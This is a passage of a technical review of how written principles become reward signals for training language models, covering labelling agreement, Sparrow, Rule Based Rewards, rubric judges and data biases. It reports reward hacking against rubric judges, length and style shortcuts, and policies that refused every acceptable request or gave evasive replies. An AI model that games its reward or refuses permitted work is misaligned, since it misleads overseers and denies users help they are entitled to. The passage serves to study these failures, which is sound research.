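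The general principles worked well for the five traits only when the reward model had 175 billion weights, the largest size tested, with a sharp improvement from 52 billion. The specific principles showed a similar jump. Because the labelling model had 175 billion weights throughout, the experiment shows how large a model has to be to learn from such labels, but not how large the labeller has to be.

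Mu and colleagues' main evidence for narrow statements is their observation that language models classify single, specific features more accurately than they rate a response against a whole policy. They give no figures for that comparison, but they report that human evaluators judged that 97 per cent of their model's responses to acceptable requests were not refusals, compared with 85 per cent for a model trained on human safety labels. That supports narrow statements over the human labels they collected, but it doesn't compare them with labels from a language model applying a general principle. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to choose principles for Constitutional AI, offers some further support. It found that models had less trouble with specific, negative principles such as "Avoid harmful content" than with abstract, positive ones such as "Benefit humanity".

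Kundu and colleagues mostly tested whether labels favoured a harmless answer over a plainly risky one, while Mu and colleagues also cared about whether a refusal apologised, stayed brief and avoided scolding. The principle "do what's best for humanity" doesn't settle those questions of style, so a developer who wants a particular style of refusal needs to specify it. General principles are more useful for harms that the rule-writers didn't foresee, provided the labelling model interprets them as intended. Kundu and colleagues call interpretation a potentially huge problem, because it depends on the model's training data and will vary with culture, language and era. They conclude that both general and specific principles have value.

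### How far labelling models agree

Recent measurements suggest that labelling responses against a whole specification is still difficult. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used three models as judges: Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each judge the full text of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, and each marked responses from OpenAI's models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Each pair of judges agreed about 70 per cent of the time. Fleiss' kappa for the three judges was 0.42, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

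Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the principles, so a more careful judge wouldn't necessarily remove it. How the verdicts were combined also had a large effect. Among the prompts where the models' answers differed most, Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models failed to comply on 9.7 per cent by majority vote, and on 49.4 per cent when a complaint from any one judge was enough. Their prompts were designed to set one value against another, so agreement is probably higher on everyday requests.

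Labellers agree more often when the criteria are narrow. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a model judge and trained annotators gave the same label on 95.4 per cent of 3,864 rubric items about medical assistance. This fits Mu and colleagues' argument, although the two studies differ in subject, judges and difficulty, and the medical one compared a model with people.

A yes-or-no question can still be open to interpretation, though. *BanglaShield* (2026), a safety benchmark for Bangla, asked two judges whether each response had complied with the user's request. They agreed on only 48.2 per cent of about 24,000 responses, largely because they treated partial answers and redirections differently. Nobody had defined what "complied" meant for a partial answer. The judges agreed 81.9 per cent of the time on whether the model had behaved correctly.

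Judges also differ in strictness. *BMMS* (2026) measured how often GPT-4o broke the absolute rules in its own specification on 40 test prompts. The main judge put the rate at 35 per cent, a Google judge at 22.5 per cent and an OpenAI judge at 42.5 per cent. The three judges still ranked the tested models in almost the same order on the study's overall measure. Differences in strictness may also matter less for comparative labels, since a strict judge is strict with both responses. But *SpecEval* (2025) found that two of its judges gave slightly higher scores to their own outputs under their own company's specification, and this kind of bias can change a comparison.

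When violations are rare, a high overall agreement rate can hide unreliable labels. In *CompOrca* (2026), a judge labelled a set of instruction-tuning data for compliance five times. Any two passes agreed on about 98 per cent of the examples, but each pass marked only around 3 per cent as non-compliant, and all five marked the same 1.28 per cent. At least one other pass therefore cleared more than half of the examples that any single pass marked. A second judge accepted only 19.5 per cent of a sample of the unanimous non-compliance labels, mainly because it applied a different standard to responses that declined to answer when the input didn't support an answer. Repeating the labelling with the first judge would reveal its random errors, but not consistent ones. Developers who need examples of violations should therefore check agreement on the violations separately.

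### Reading the principles back out of the labels

After all this, the labels may encode something other than the written principles. Inverse constitutional AI is a way to look for such differences. It starts with a set of labelled pairs and searches for a short list of principles that would reproduce the labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, state the problem as

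$$\max_{c}\;\mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\;p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n$$

Here p_o is the original set of labels, and p_M(c) is the set that a language model M produces when its prompt contains the constitution c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets match, and n is the maximum number of principles. The algorithm has five steps.

1. A language model reads each labelled pair and suggests principles that could explain the choice.
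2. A program groups similar suggestions together.
3. It keeps one suggestion from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the program counts how often the result matches the original label.
5. The program discards principles that rarely apply or don't help, then keeps the best n.

Findeis and colleagues tested whether a constitution could override a model's own preferences by reversing a set of human labels, so that the worse response counted as better. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed labels. When given a constitution extracted from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66 per cent of the labels on new pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions. A weaker model may therefore fail to apply a principle that conflicts with its usual preferences, even when the principle is in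 its prompt.

The method can also uncover habits that the labellers never wrote down. In two large sets of human preferences, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, the principle "choose the overly long response" applied to nearly every pair and matched the label in about 57 per cent of those cases. In AlpacaEval, a smaller set, a principle favouring numbered lists applied to only about an eighth of the pairs but matched the label in 73 per cent of them. A developer who had labelled data for harmlessness and found such a principle near the top of the list would have reason to check the labels.

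The extracted principles can be too specific to be useful. Henneking and Beger found a principle to favour responses that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They changed the prompt to ask for more general principles and chose the most typical suggestion from each group instead of a random one. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports that the original method produced principles about hashtags and spacing, while a revised version produced broader ones with stated exceptions.

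Henneking and Beger also tested how well extracted principles reproduced labels that weren't used to extract them. On synthetic data built from five known principles, the original algorithm and their two improved versions matched 92 to 94 per cent of the labels. On 500 pairs from Anthropic's real harmlessness data, all three matched about 61 per cent, while an irrelevant constitution, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs, matched 56.6 per cent. The method recovers principles well when the responses differ clearly, but has so far explained little of a dataset full of close comparisons.

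Even a good match doesn't prove that the labellers used the extracted principles. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well, and *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that there can be several unrelated or even conflicting reasons for a single choice. If the compliant response in every pair is also the longer one, "follow the principle" and "choose the longer response" both reproduce the labels. To tell them apart, a developer needs pairs in which the shorter response complies.

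## How the labels become a reward

During reinforcement learning, the critic has to score every response the policy writes, none of which a labeller has seen. Developers therefore build a critic that extends the labels, or the principles behind them, to new text. They have published five main designs.

| Critic | Input besides the conversation | What developers train | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | Nothing | A language model, on preference pairs | A score with no fixed range |
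| Rule classifier | One rule | A language model, on yes-or-no labels | The probability of a violation |
| Rule-based reward | Yes-or-no statements, in a judge's prompt | About twenty weights | A weighted sum, added to a helpfulness score |
| Principle-reading reward model | Any written principle | A language model, on examples labelled under many principles | A score under that principle |
| Rubric judge | Weighted criteria for the prompt | Usually nothing | A share of the available points |

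### Preference models

A preference model is a language model with a different last step. Instead of predicting the next token, it converts its internal representation of the final token into a single number, r(x, y). Developers usually train it with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. This treats the probability that one response beats another as a function of the difference between their scores:

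$$P(y_w \succ y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here y_w is the response that the labeller preferred and y_l is the other one. Training minimises the average of the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Suppose the model gives the preferred response a score of 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. If the labeller had preferred the other response, the same scores would give a probability of 0.18 and a loss of 1.70, and training would push the scores strongly in the opposite direction.

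With hard labels, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing them apart. With a soft label p, the loss is lowest when the gap equals log(p/(1−p)), which is 1.39 for a label of 0.80 and 0.20 for a label of 0.55. Soft labels like those in Constitutional AI therefore teach the reward model how far apart the scores should be as well as which response is better.

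The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt would leave it unchanged. No particular score therefore separates compliance from violation, and a response that scores 3 may still break the principle if the other response was worse. Glaese and colleagues partly fixed this in Sparrow's preference model by letting raters mark comparisons in which every response was poor, then training the model to score those responses below zero. They also added a random response from another conversation to each comparison, which taught the model to penalise off-topic answers.

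A more serious weakness of principle-guided training is that the reward model never receives the principles. It has to infer them from what the preferred responses have in common, so a developer who changes a principle has to relabel the data and train the model again.

### Sparrow's rule classifier

Sparrow's rule classifier avoids this weakness because it receives the rule along with the dialogue. Glaese and colleagues built it from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. They trained it to raise the probability of the token "Yes" or "No", depending on whether a human rater had marked a violation. They trained only the top 16 of its 80 layers and froze the rest. The policy and the preference model shared the frozen layers, which saved a lot of memory.

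To see whether the rule text helped, the researchers trained two classifiers to detect whether a dialogue broke any rule. One read the rules, and the other was a general safety classifier that did not. They trained both on 70 per cent of 538 dialogues and tested them on the rest. The classifier with the rules reached an AUC of 0.85, and the one without them reached 0.77. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random violating dialogue above a random compliant one, so guessing gives 0.5. With half the training data, the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.69. The test set had only about 160 dialogues, and the classifiers produced their outputs in different ways, so the rule text may not explain the whole difference.

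For reinforcement learning, a program averaged the classifier's scores over all the rules and added the result to the preference score. Before adding the two, it rescaled each by its own running mean and standard deviation, because the classifier's scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, while the preference score has no limits. It also added simple programmed rewards for valid and concise replies.

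With averaging, a single violation lowers the score only slightly. If a response clearly follows 22 rules and has a 1 per cent chance of having followed the 23rd, its average is still 0.96. Sparrow also used reranking, in which it generated eight candidate responses and showed the user the one with the highest score. For reranking, Glaese and colleagues multiplied the 23 probabilities and took the 23rd root, which gives 0.82 for the same response. This penalty is larger, but a much higher preference score could still outweigh it.

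Training on the preference score alone produced responses that people liked better but that broke the rules more often. Adding the rule score lowered the violation rate. The finished agent, Sparrow, had an 8 per cent violation rate under probing, a 2022 result for one model and one group of paid participants. The rate varied widely between rules, and Sparrow did not improve on those against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice.

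Glaese and colleagues had collected less data for all five of those rules, and they suggest two further causes. Sparrow could find web pages that supported bad answers, and many of the people who supplied the preference labels had never worked with the rules. Those people may have preferred responses that broke the rules, in which case one half of the reward would have favored responses that the other half penalized.

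### Fitting the weights in Rule Based Rewards

Sparrow's developers added two scores without checking that the total ranked responses correctly. Mu and colleagues point to this difference from their own method, which adjusts the rule part until the total gives the intended order:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y)=R_{\text{help}}(x,y)+\sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

R_help is the score from a preference model trained only on helpfulness. Most of the features φ_i are the judge's probabilities that statements such as "criticises the user's request" are true. A few are summaries, such as the probability that the response is ideal in every respect, which a program computes by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant statements. Firm refusals use 20 features in all.

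The weights w_i come from the responses that a model wrote to order, where the policy document already determines the ranking. For each pair in which y_a should rank above y_b, the hinge loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{total}}(x,y_b)-R_{\text{total}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs. A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better response leads by at least 1, so the fitting has no reason to widen that gap any further.

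The bomb request illustrates this, with invented helpfulness scores. A helpfulness model would give a higher score to the response that provides what the user asked for.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgmental | Complies | Total after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Forbidden content | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.0 |

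With all weights at zero, the responses are ranked in exactly the reverse of the correct order. The ideal refusal should score higher than the judgmental one, and the loss for that pair is 1 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. Compared with the forbidden content, the ideal refusal gives a loss of 1.8 and the judgmental refusal gives 1.7, so the mean loss over the three pairs is 1.53. Weights of +1.5 for refusing, −1.5 for judgmental language and −2 for complying produce the totals in the last column. Each response now leads the next by more than 1, so the loss is zero.

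These totals assume that the judge is always right. If it misses the condescension in the judgmental refusal and gives the statement about it a probability of 0, the response keeps its 1.5 for refusing and loses nothing. Its total is then 1.8, higher than the ideal refusal's, and well-fitted weights can't correct the judge's error.

Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and it made a large difference to style. When Mu and colleagues used their hand-set scores instead of fitted weights, the trained policy gave an ideally worded refusal to only 2.9 per cent of the requests that called for one. Multiplying the hand-set scores by 10 raised this to 67.5 per cent, and using fitted weights raised it to 76.7 per cent. The original scores were probably too small to outweigh differences in helpfulness.

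The main results come from larger models. Members of the research team evaluated the responses without knowing which model had written each one. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages before it, so a policy needs to do well on both to get a high F1.

| Training data or reward | No unsafe content (%) | Acceptable requests not refused (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
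| Human safety data added | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards added | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The advantage of Rule Based Rewards over human safety data is well outside the margin of error and comes entirely from fewer refusals. The advantage over helpfulness data alone is 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so it could be chance. The rules' contribution is clearer in a test on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. An automatic moderation model found no disallowed content in 73.7 per cent of responses from the helpfulness-only policy, compared with 95.9 per cent with Rule Based Rewards. The figure with human safety data was 99.0 per cent, so human data is the better choice if only unsafe content matters.

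The rule part can also correct an existing reward model. After Mu and colleagues added it to the overcautious reward model trained on human safety data, the share of acceptable requests answered by the resulting medium-sized policy rose by about 16 percentage points.

The method depends on principles that break down into statements a judge can check. Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to qualities like how good an essay is. They suggest using rules for the parts that are easy to state, such as a ban on slang, and leaving qualities such as coherence to a model trained on human preferences.

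### Reward models that read the principle

Sparrow's classifier could in principle have taken a new rule as input, but it was trained on only a fixed set of rules. Later researchers trained reward models on many different principles so that a developer could write a new principle and use it immediately.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, built their training data in four steps.

1. A language model writes two responses to each of about 9,800 prompts.
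2. The same model compares the two under each principle separately, once in each order to cancel out position bias.
3. A program draws a random subset of the principles for each example and replaces some with their opposites. The opposite of being concise, for instance, is to avoid addressing the question directly.
4. The principle with the strongest preference in either direction decides the label.

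Suppose "be concise" slightly favours response A and "be specific" strongly favours response B, so the label is B. Replacing "be specific" with its opposite, which strongly favours A, changes the label to A, although the responses stay the same. A reward model can't learn such labels from the responses alone, so it has to use the principles in its input.

Changing the principles changed the reward model's behaviour. With principles about helpfulness, it matched human labels on 72.1 per cent of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 64.1 per cent of its harmlessness comparisons. With principles about safety, the figures were 59.2 and 71.2 per cent. Sun and colleagues also used new principles to forbid tricks they had seen the policy use.

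The effect on trained policies was smaller. In a multiple-choice test, training a base model with harmlessness principles raised its harmlessness score from 0.91 to 0.93, and training with honesty principles raised its honesty score from 0.77 to 0.80. These runs lasted only 20 to 50 training steps, and the base model's high starting scores left little room for improvement.

The full assistant, Dromedary-2, scored 7.4 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades. Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat, which started from the same base model and used over a million human preference labels, scored 6.9. But Dromedary-2 had already scored 6.9 before reinforcement learning, so the reward model added about half a point. The paper lists Dromedary-2 as using no human preference labels, although its reward model was pretrained on 160,000 existing human comparisons from Anthropic.

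In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used more varied principles and a different kind of training. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and kept 50 for testing. They used the other 150 in about 4,000 training examples. Each example has a principle, a prompt and a list of responses ranked by a panel of language models. Together, the lists are equivalent to about 173,000 pairs of responses.

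The reward model is a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It reads the principle and the whole list of responses, reasons in writing, then scores each response and ranks them all. Yu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended mostly on how closely its evaluation matched the panel's. Confusing a very good response with a poor one reduced the reward more than confusing two poor ones. A smaller part of the reward was for a complete and readable format.

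RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length when judging correctness. With all three models told to put accuracy first, the trained model chose the right response 86.4 per cent of the time, compared with 77.4 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 75.0 per cent for Qwen3-8B without this training. On RABench, Yu and colleagues' own benchmark of unfamiliar principles, the trained model ranked 81.9 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 82.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 71.3 per cent for untrained Qwen3-8B.

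RABench partly measures agreement with other language models, because four of them, including GPT-4.1, produced its answer key. Yu and colleagues produced the training labels by a similar process. Human annotators checked the benchmark and removed rankings they thought were invalid, so the key is better than the models' rankings alone. Even so, these scores probably make both GPT-4.1 and the trained model look better than they are.

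When Yu and colleagues trained the model to imitate correct evaluations instead of using reinforcement learning, it scored 62.3 per cent on RABench, which was worse than before training. They think it memorised its examples. Turning off the written reasoning lowered the score from 81.9 to 73.9 per cent.

A reward model that takes principles as input also depends on how well they are written. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, "good responses should be accurate and detailed" could work worse than the empty principle "good responses are preferred". The first principle does not rank accuracy and detail, and those test items pair a detailed wrong answer with a short correct one. Stating that correctness came first improved the reward model's accuracy considerably.

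### Judges with weighted rubrics

A rubric judge decides whether each criterion on its list holds, and a program turns the verdicts into a number. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula as

$$R(x,y)=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here s_i is 1 if criterion i holds and 0 if it doesn't, and w_i is the criterion's weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a mistake. Dividing by the sum of the positive weights makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. The clip keeps the result between 0 and 1.

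A hypothetical rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to seek emergency care, 3 for naming the likely cause and 2 for using plain language, and subtracts 4 for recommending a dangerous drug. A response that names the likely cause in plain language but never mentions emergency care gets 5 out of 10, or 0.5. A response that only tells the user to seek emergency care also gets 0.5. A response that does all three but also recommends the dangerous drug gets 0.6, the highest score of the three responses.

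*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies a weakness in the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for missing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones. One alternative is to group criteria that must all hold and score the group as a single item. In *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to behave safely, some criteria are non-negotiable, and breaking one gives the whole category a penalty score, however well the response does on the rest of it.

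The reward also depends on how negative criteria are scored. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives points for each mistake a response avoids, then divides the total by the sum of the weights' absolute values. An empty reply to the chest-pain question would then earn 4 out of 14, or 0.29, for not recommending the drug. With clipping it would earn 0, but so would a reply that recommends the drug and meets only the plain-language criterion. Neither problem affected the paper's experiments, because all their criteria had positive weights.

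Adding up the verdicts also ignores connections between criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that many methods score criteria as if they were independent, even when one depends on another. For example, if one criterion asks for the right drug and another for its correct dose, a judge might give credit for the dose even though the drug is wrong.

Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts creates a different problem. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that two criteria with equal weights can contribute unequal amounts to the reward. Suppose a judge's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when a response satisfies one criterion, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 for another. Satisfying the first then earns four times as much reward. Fitted weights like those in Rule Based Rewards can compensate for this, but hand-written weights usually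 don't.

A developer can avoid the arithmetic by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this implicit aggregation, and uses "explicit" for the method in which the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion. Implicit aggregation removes the need to tune the weights but makes it harder to find out which criterion caused a bad score.

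The reward can be no more accurate than the verdicts, whichever formula a developer uses. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts with the majority vote of three leading models on responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. "Wrongly credited" is the share of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a criterion that the majority rejected.

| Judge | Medical: agreement (%) | Medical: wrongly credited (%) | Science: agreement (%) | Science: wrongly credited (%) |
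|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 93.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 67.5 | 31.0 |

The weaker judges mostly erred by crediting responses for criteria they didn't meet. This is more dangerous for training than withholding credit that was due, because the policy is rewarded each time it repeats a wrongly credited response.

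### Distilling the principles or judging directly

A preference model distils the principles, which means they affect the reward only through the model's training data. A rubric judge or a rule-based reward applies them directly. Mu and colleagues argue that distillation can lose information, because the data has to cover every instruction and be balanced so that the reward model learns the intended behaviour. The human data in their first attempt was poorly balanced, and the policy refused every acceptable request in their test set. A direct reward penalises such a refusal as soon as the policy produces one, provided the judge recognises it.

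Direct rewards are also faster to fix, because a change to the judge's prompt takes effect immediately. With a distilled reward, the developer may discover the mistake only after a full training run, and then has to collect new labels and start again.

The main argument against judging responses directly is that it takes more compute. Distillation requires a fixed number of labels, such as the roughly 183,000 comparisons in Constitutional AI, no matter how long the policy trains afterwards. The resulting reward model still has to score every response, but it does so in one pass without generating text. A judge is often a larger model and may need a separate call for each criterion.

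*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that judge calls take up most of the time in each training step. With 64 prompts and 8 responses to each, a step needs 512 calls, and 1,000 steps need 512,000. At Lambert's figure of less than a cent per label, that would cost at most about 5,000 dollars. Using a separate call for each of ten criteria would raise that maximum to about 50,000 dollars. A large company can afford this, but many research groups can't, and the cost encourages them to use cheaper judges. Mahmoud and colleagues say cost is part of the reason weak judges remain common, since GPT-OSS-120B is much more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini.

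Several methods reduce the expense. *Rubric-Grounded RL* has a strong model write the rubrics once, before training, and a cheaper one apply them during training. *RUBAS* replaces nearly all of its judge's work with ordinary programs that check, for example, whether an agent called the right tool. RewardAnything scores all the responses to a prompt in one call, whereas comparing every pair of 10 responses would take 45 calls.

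The evidence that distillation itself causes the loss is weaker than the argument for it. Mu and colleagues compared a judge's direct verdicts with a reward model trained on human labels, so both the labeller and the method changed. To isolate the effect of distillation, an experiment would train a reward model on the same judge's verdicts and compare the policies trained with each, but none of these papers reports one. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from RewardAnything's training and input, its accuracy on RABench fell from 81.9 to 67.4 per cent. But the principle changes from one RABench item to the next, so a model that isn't given it is bound to do badly. A developer with one stable set of principles might lose much less accuracy.

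Sparrow's comparison is closer to that situation, because the rules were the same in training and testing, and the classifier that read them still did better. Together, these results support keeping the principle's text in the critic's input. They are weaker evidence against training the critic's weights, since Sparrow's classifier and RewardAnything were both trained and still read the principle whenever they scored a response.

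## How gaps in the examples become errors in the reward

A reward model can match every label in its training data and still reward behaviour that its developers don't want, because several rules can fit the same labels.

### When every good response is a refusal

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 requests for dangerous help, each paired with a refusal and a set of instructions, and the label always favours the refusal. A critic that gives 5 points to any refusal and 0 to anything else ranks all 1,000 pairs correctly. Its Bradley–Terry loss is log(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.007 per pair. A critic that gives refusals 5 points only when the request is dangerous has exactly the same loss. Setting aside some of the pairs as a test wouldn't distinguish the two critics, because both would rank those pairs correctly too.

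The two critics give different scores when a user asks "How can I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program. The first critic gives 5 points for refusing and 0 for a correct answer, so a policy trained on its scores does best by refusing everything.

A few counterexamples may not be enough. Suppose the developer adds harmless requests for which answering is better, so that refusals now win three quarters of the comparisons between a refusal and an answer. A critic that only checks whether a response is a refusal would minimise its loss by scoring refusals log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10 points, above answers on every prompt. To do better, it has to consider the request too, and it needs enough examples to learn which requests call for a refusal.

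### The OpenAI model that refused everything

The first policy that Mu and colleagues trained with human safety data got a "perfect" safety score but refused every acceptable request in their test set. A safety score therefore means little without a measure of over-refusal.

The researchers traced the problem to the comparison data. They had asked annotators to collect diverse responses to each prompt, but had not said how many of the acceptable requests should have a refusal as a bad example. Only a third of the data for those requests contained one. As a result, refusals appeared as good responses three times as often as they appeared as bad ones.

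The safety data made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's training data. It could still have this effect because the other 99 per cent had no requests for unsafe content, and so probably taught the reward model little about refusals. On acceptable requests, the reward model gave refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers, so a policy that refused everything lost very little on those requests and scored high on the dangerous ones.

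To repair the data, Mu and colleagues wrote about 50 refusals and, for every acceptable request, replaced one of the less-than-ideal responses with one of these refusals. The second policy no longer refused everything, but it still refused about 15 per cent of acceptable requests in their main results, where it was the human-data baseline. The small number of refusals may be one reason. With roughly 2,700 acceptable requests in the training set, each refusal would have appeared more than 50 times, and a reward model could learn to give those particular wordings low scores without learning that refusing was the mistake.

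### Instructions that favoured evasion

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a similar problem with Anthropic's first assistant. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

The labelling instructions were part of the cause. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then chose the *more harmful* of two responses, because Anthropic wanted to explore how far the model could be pushed. The other response counted as the better one, even if it was a flat "I can't answer that." The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid, but few thoughtful replies that explained why a request was harmful. Refusing is also easier to learn than helping, since the model only has to recognise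 a harmful request.

Anthropic partly fixed the evasiveness by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and planned to have workers choose the best response. In the Constitutional AI paper, the reward model for the older type of assistant still used the old labels, and Bai and colleagues think it probably kept rewarding evasiveness.

Labellers can also introduce a rule that nobody gave them. Those who favoured replies with a US suicide hotline number were presumably trying to reward practical help. But if none of the examples penalises a number the user can't call, a critic can learn that any hotline number improves a reply.

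### Length, tone and apologies

The best-known shortcut for a reward model is to favour longer responses. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) cite earlier findings that the longer response is preferred in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs in open datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. They trained a reward model with 9 billion weights on a public preference dataset and tested it on RM-Bench. The model chose the correct response 87.6 per cent of the time when that response was also longer or more heavily formatted, and 70.6 per cent of the time when both responses had the same style. Accuracy fell to 42.4 per cent, worse than guessing, when the wrong response was longer or more heavily formatted.

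They then retrained the model on the same pairs, weighting each pair according to its estimated effect on the benchmark. Accuracy rose to 56.6 per cent on the hardest comparisons but fell to 73.6 per cent on the easiest. The new model relied less on style, but it was no better at recognising correct answers when the styles matched (69.1 per cent). This supports the view that the bias came from the data, since the responses and labels were unchanged. The new weights also made the model much worse on sensitive prompts for which it should have rewarded an answer, and the researchers traced most of that damage to a small group of training pairs.

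Tone can have the same effect. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) includes a set of pairs in which the politer response counts as better. The politer responses were 29 per cent longer and contained 37 per cent more hedging words, and 41 per cent of them had an exclamation mark, while none of the others did. After training, the reward model's preferences on a separate test set correlated more strongly with hedging (0.26, compared with 0.07 for the original model). The harmful responses in that test set contained more hedging, which may explain why the model still preferred them in 9.5 per cent of cases.

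Balancing the data for one feature doesn't always stop that feature from predicting preference. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for simple patterns that separate preferred responses from rejected ones. In a subset built to be length-neutral, differences in word count still almost doubled the odds of rejection. The names of Harry Potter houses also predicted which response was preferred, an accidental pattern from one topic that a developer would be unlikely to look for.

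An apology is harder to deal with because the principle requires one. Mu and colleagues give a simplified version of their labelling rule for requests that call for a firm refusal. A short apology with a statement that the assistant can't help gets 7 points, each flaw removes a point, and any response with forbidden content gets 1 point. Apologies will therefore be common among the best responses and rare among the worst. The critic needs examples of responses that apologise and then provide the forbidden content anyway to learn that an apology isn't enough.

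### Ambiguous labels

Some pairs have no clear winner, and a reward model trained on them may not reproduce its own training labels. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness to compare two versions of a small open reward model, trained with and without that dataset. Training on it raised agreement with the human labels from 57 to 74 per cent, so the trained model still disagreed with 26 per cent of the labels it had learned from.

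The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo mark each response as helpful or not and harmless or not, and derived a preference from those marks. The last column below shows how often this preference matched the human label when GPT-4 Turbo marked the responses differently.

| Reward model before training on the dataset | After training | Share of pairs (%) | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the human label (%) |
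|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the label | Agreed | 48 | 86 |
| Disagreed | Agreed | 26 | 74 |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18 | 34 |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8 | 47 |

Where the reward model kept disagreeing with the human label, GPT-4 Turbo usually disagreed with it too. Some of the reward model's apparent errors may therefore be mistakes in the labels, although two models can also share a bias. GPT-4 Turbo gave both responses the same marks in 73 per cent of all pairs, and when the researchers read samples, they often couldn't tell the responses apart. Labels on such pairs are probably close to random with respect to the principle, which makes length or tone more likely to decide the score.

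The trained model learned much of what the dataset was meant to teach. With other features held constant, it scored a harmless response 2.09 points higher than a harmful one, whereas the earlier model had scored it 0.85 points lower. But when another model rewrote a sample of the responses in a different tone while keeping their meaning, the trained model's agreement with the labels fell from 74 to 71 per cent. The only significant cause was a change in how positive the text sounded. The effect is small, and Revel and colleagues warn that a different model gives some marks that differ from GPT-4 Turbo's.

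### Critics that ignore the prompt

Whether a refusal is right depends on the request, so a critic has to use the prompt as well as the response. Ordinary preference pairs do little to teach this, because both responses answer the same prompt and the critic can often pick the better one from the responses alone.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built a test for this called Contrast Instructions. A program searches existing datasets for pairs of prompts that look alike but need different answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. The reward model should score each prompt's own answer above the other prompt's answer, and score each answer higher with its own prompt than with the other prompt.

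Reward models built from LLaMA-7B got the first task right 53.6 per cent of the time and the second 49.4 per cent, averaged over four datasets, where guessing would give 50 per cent. People were right about 82 per cent of the time on both, though this estimate comes from three of the paper's authors judging 100 examples. The researchers tried replacing words with synonyms in the training data, and averaging each score with those of similar training examples. Together, these changes raised accuracy only to 57.3 and 54.1 per cent.

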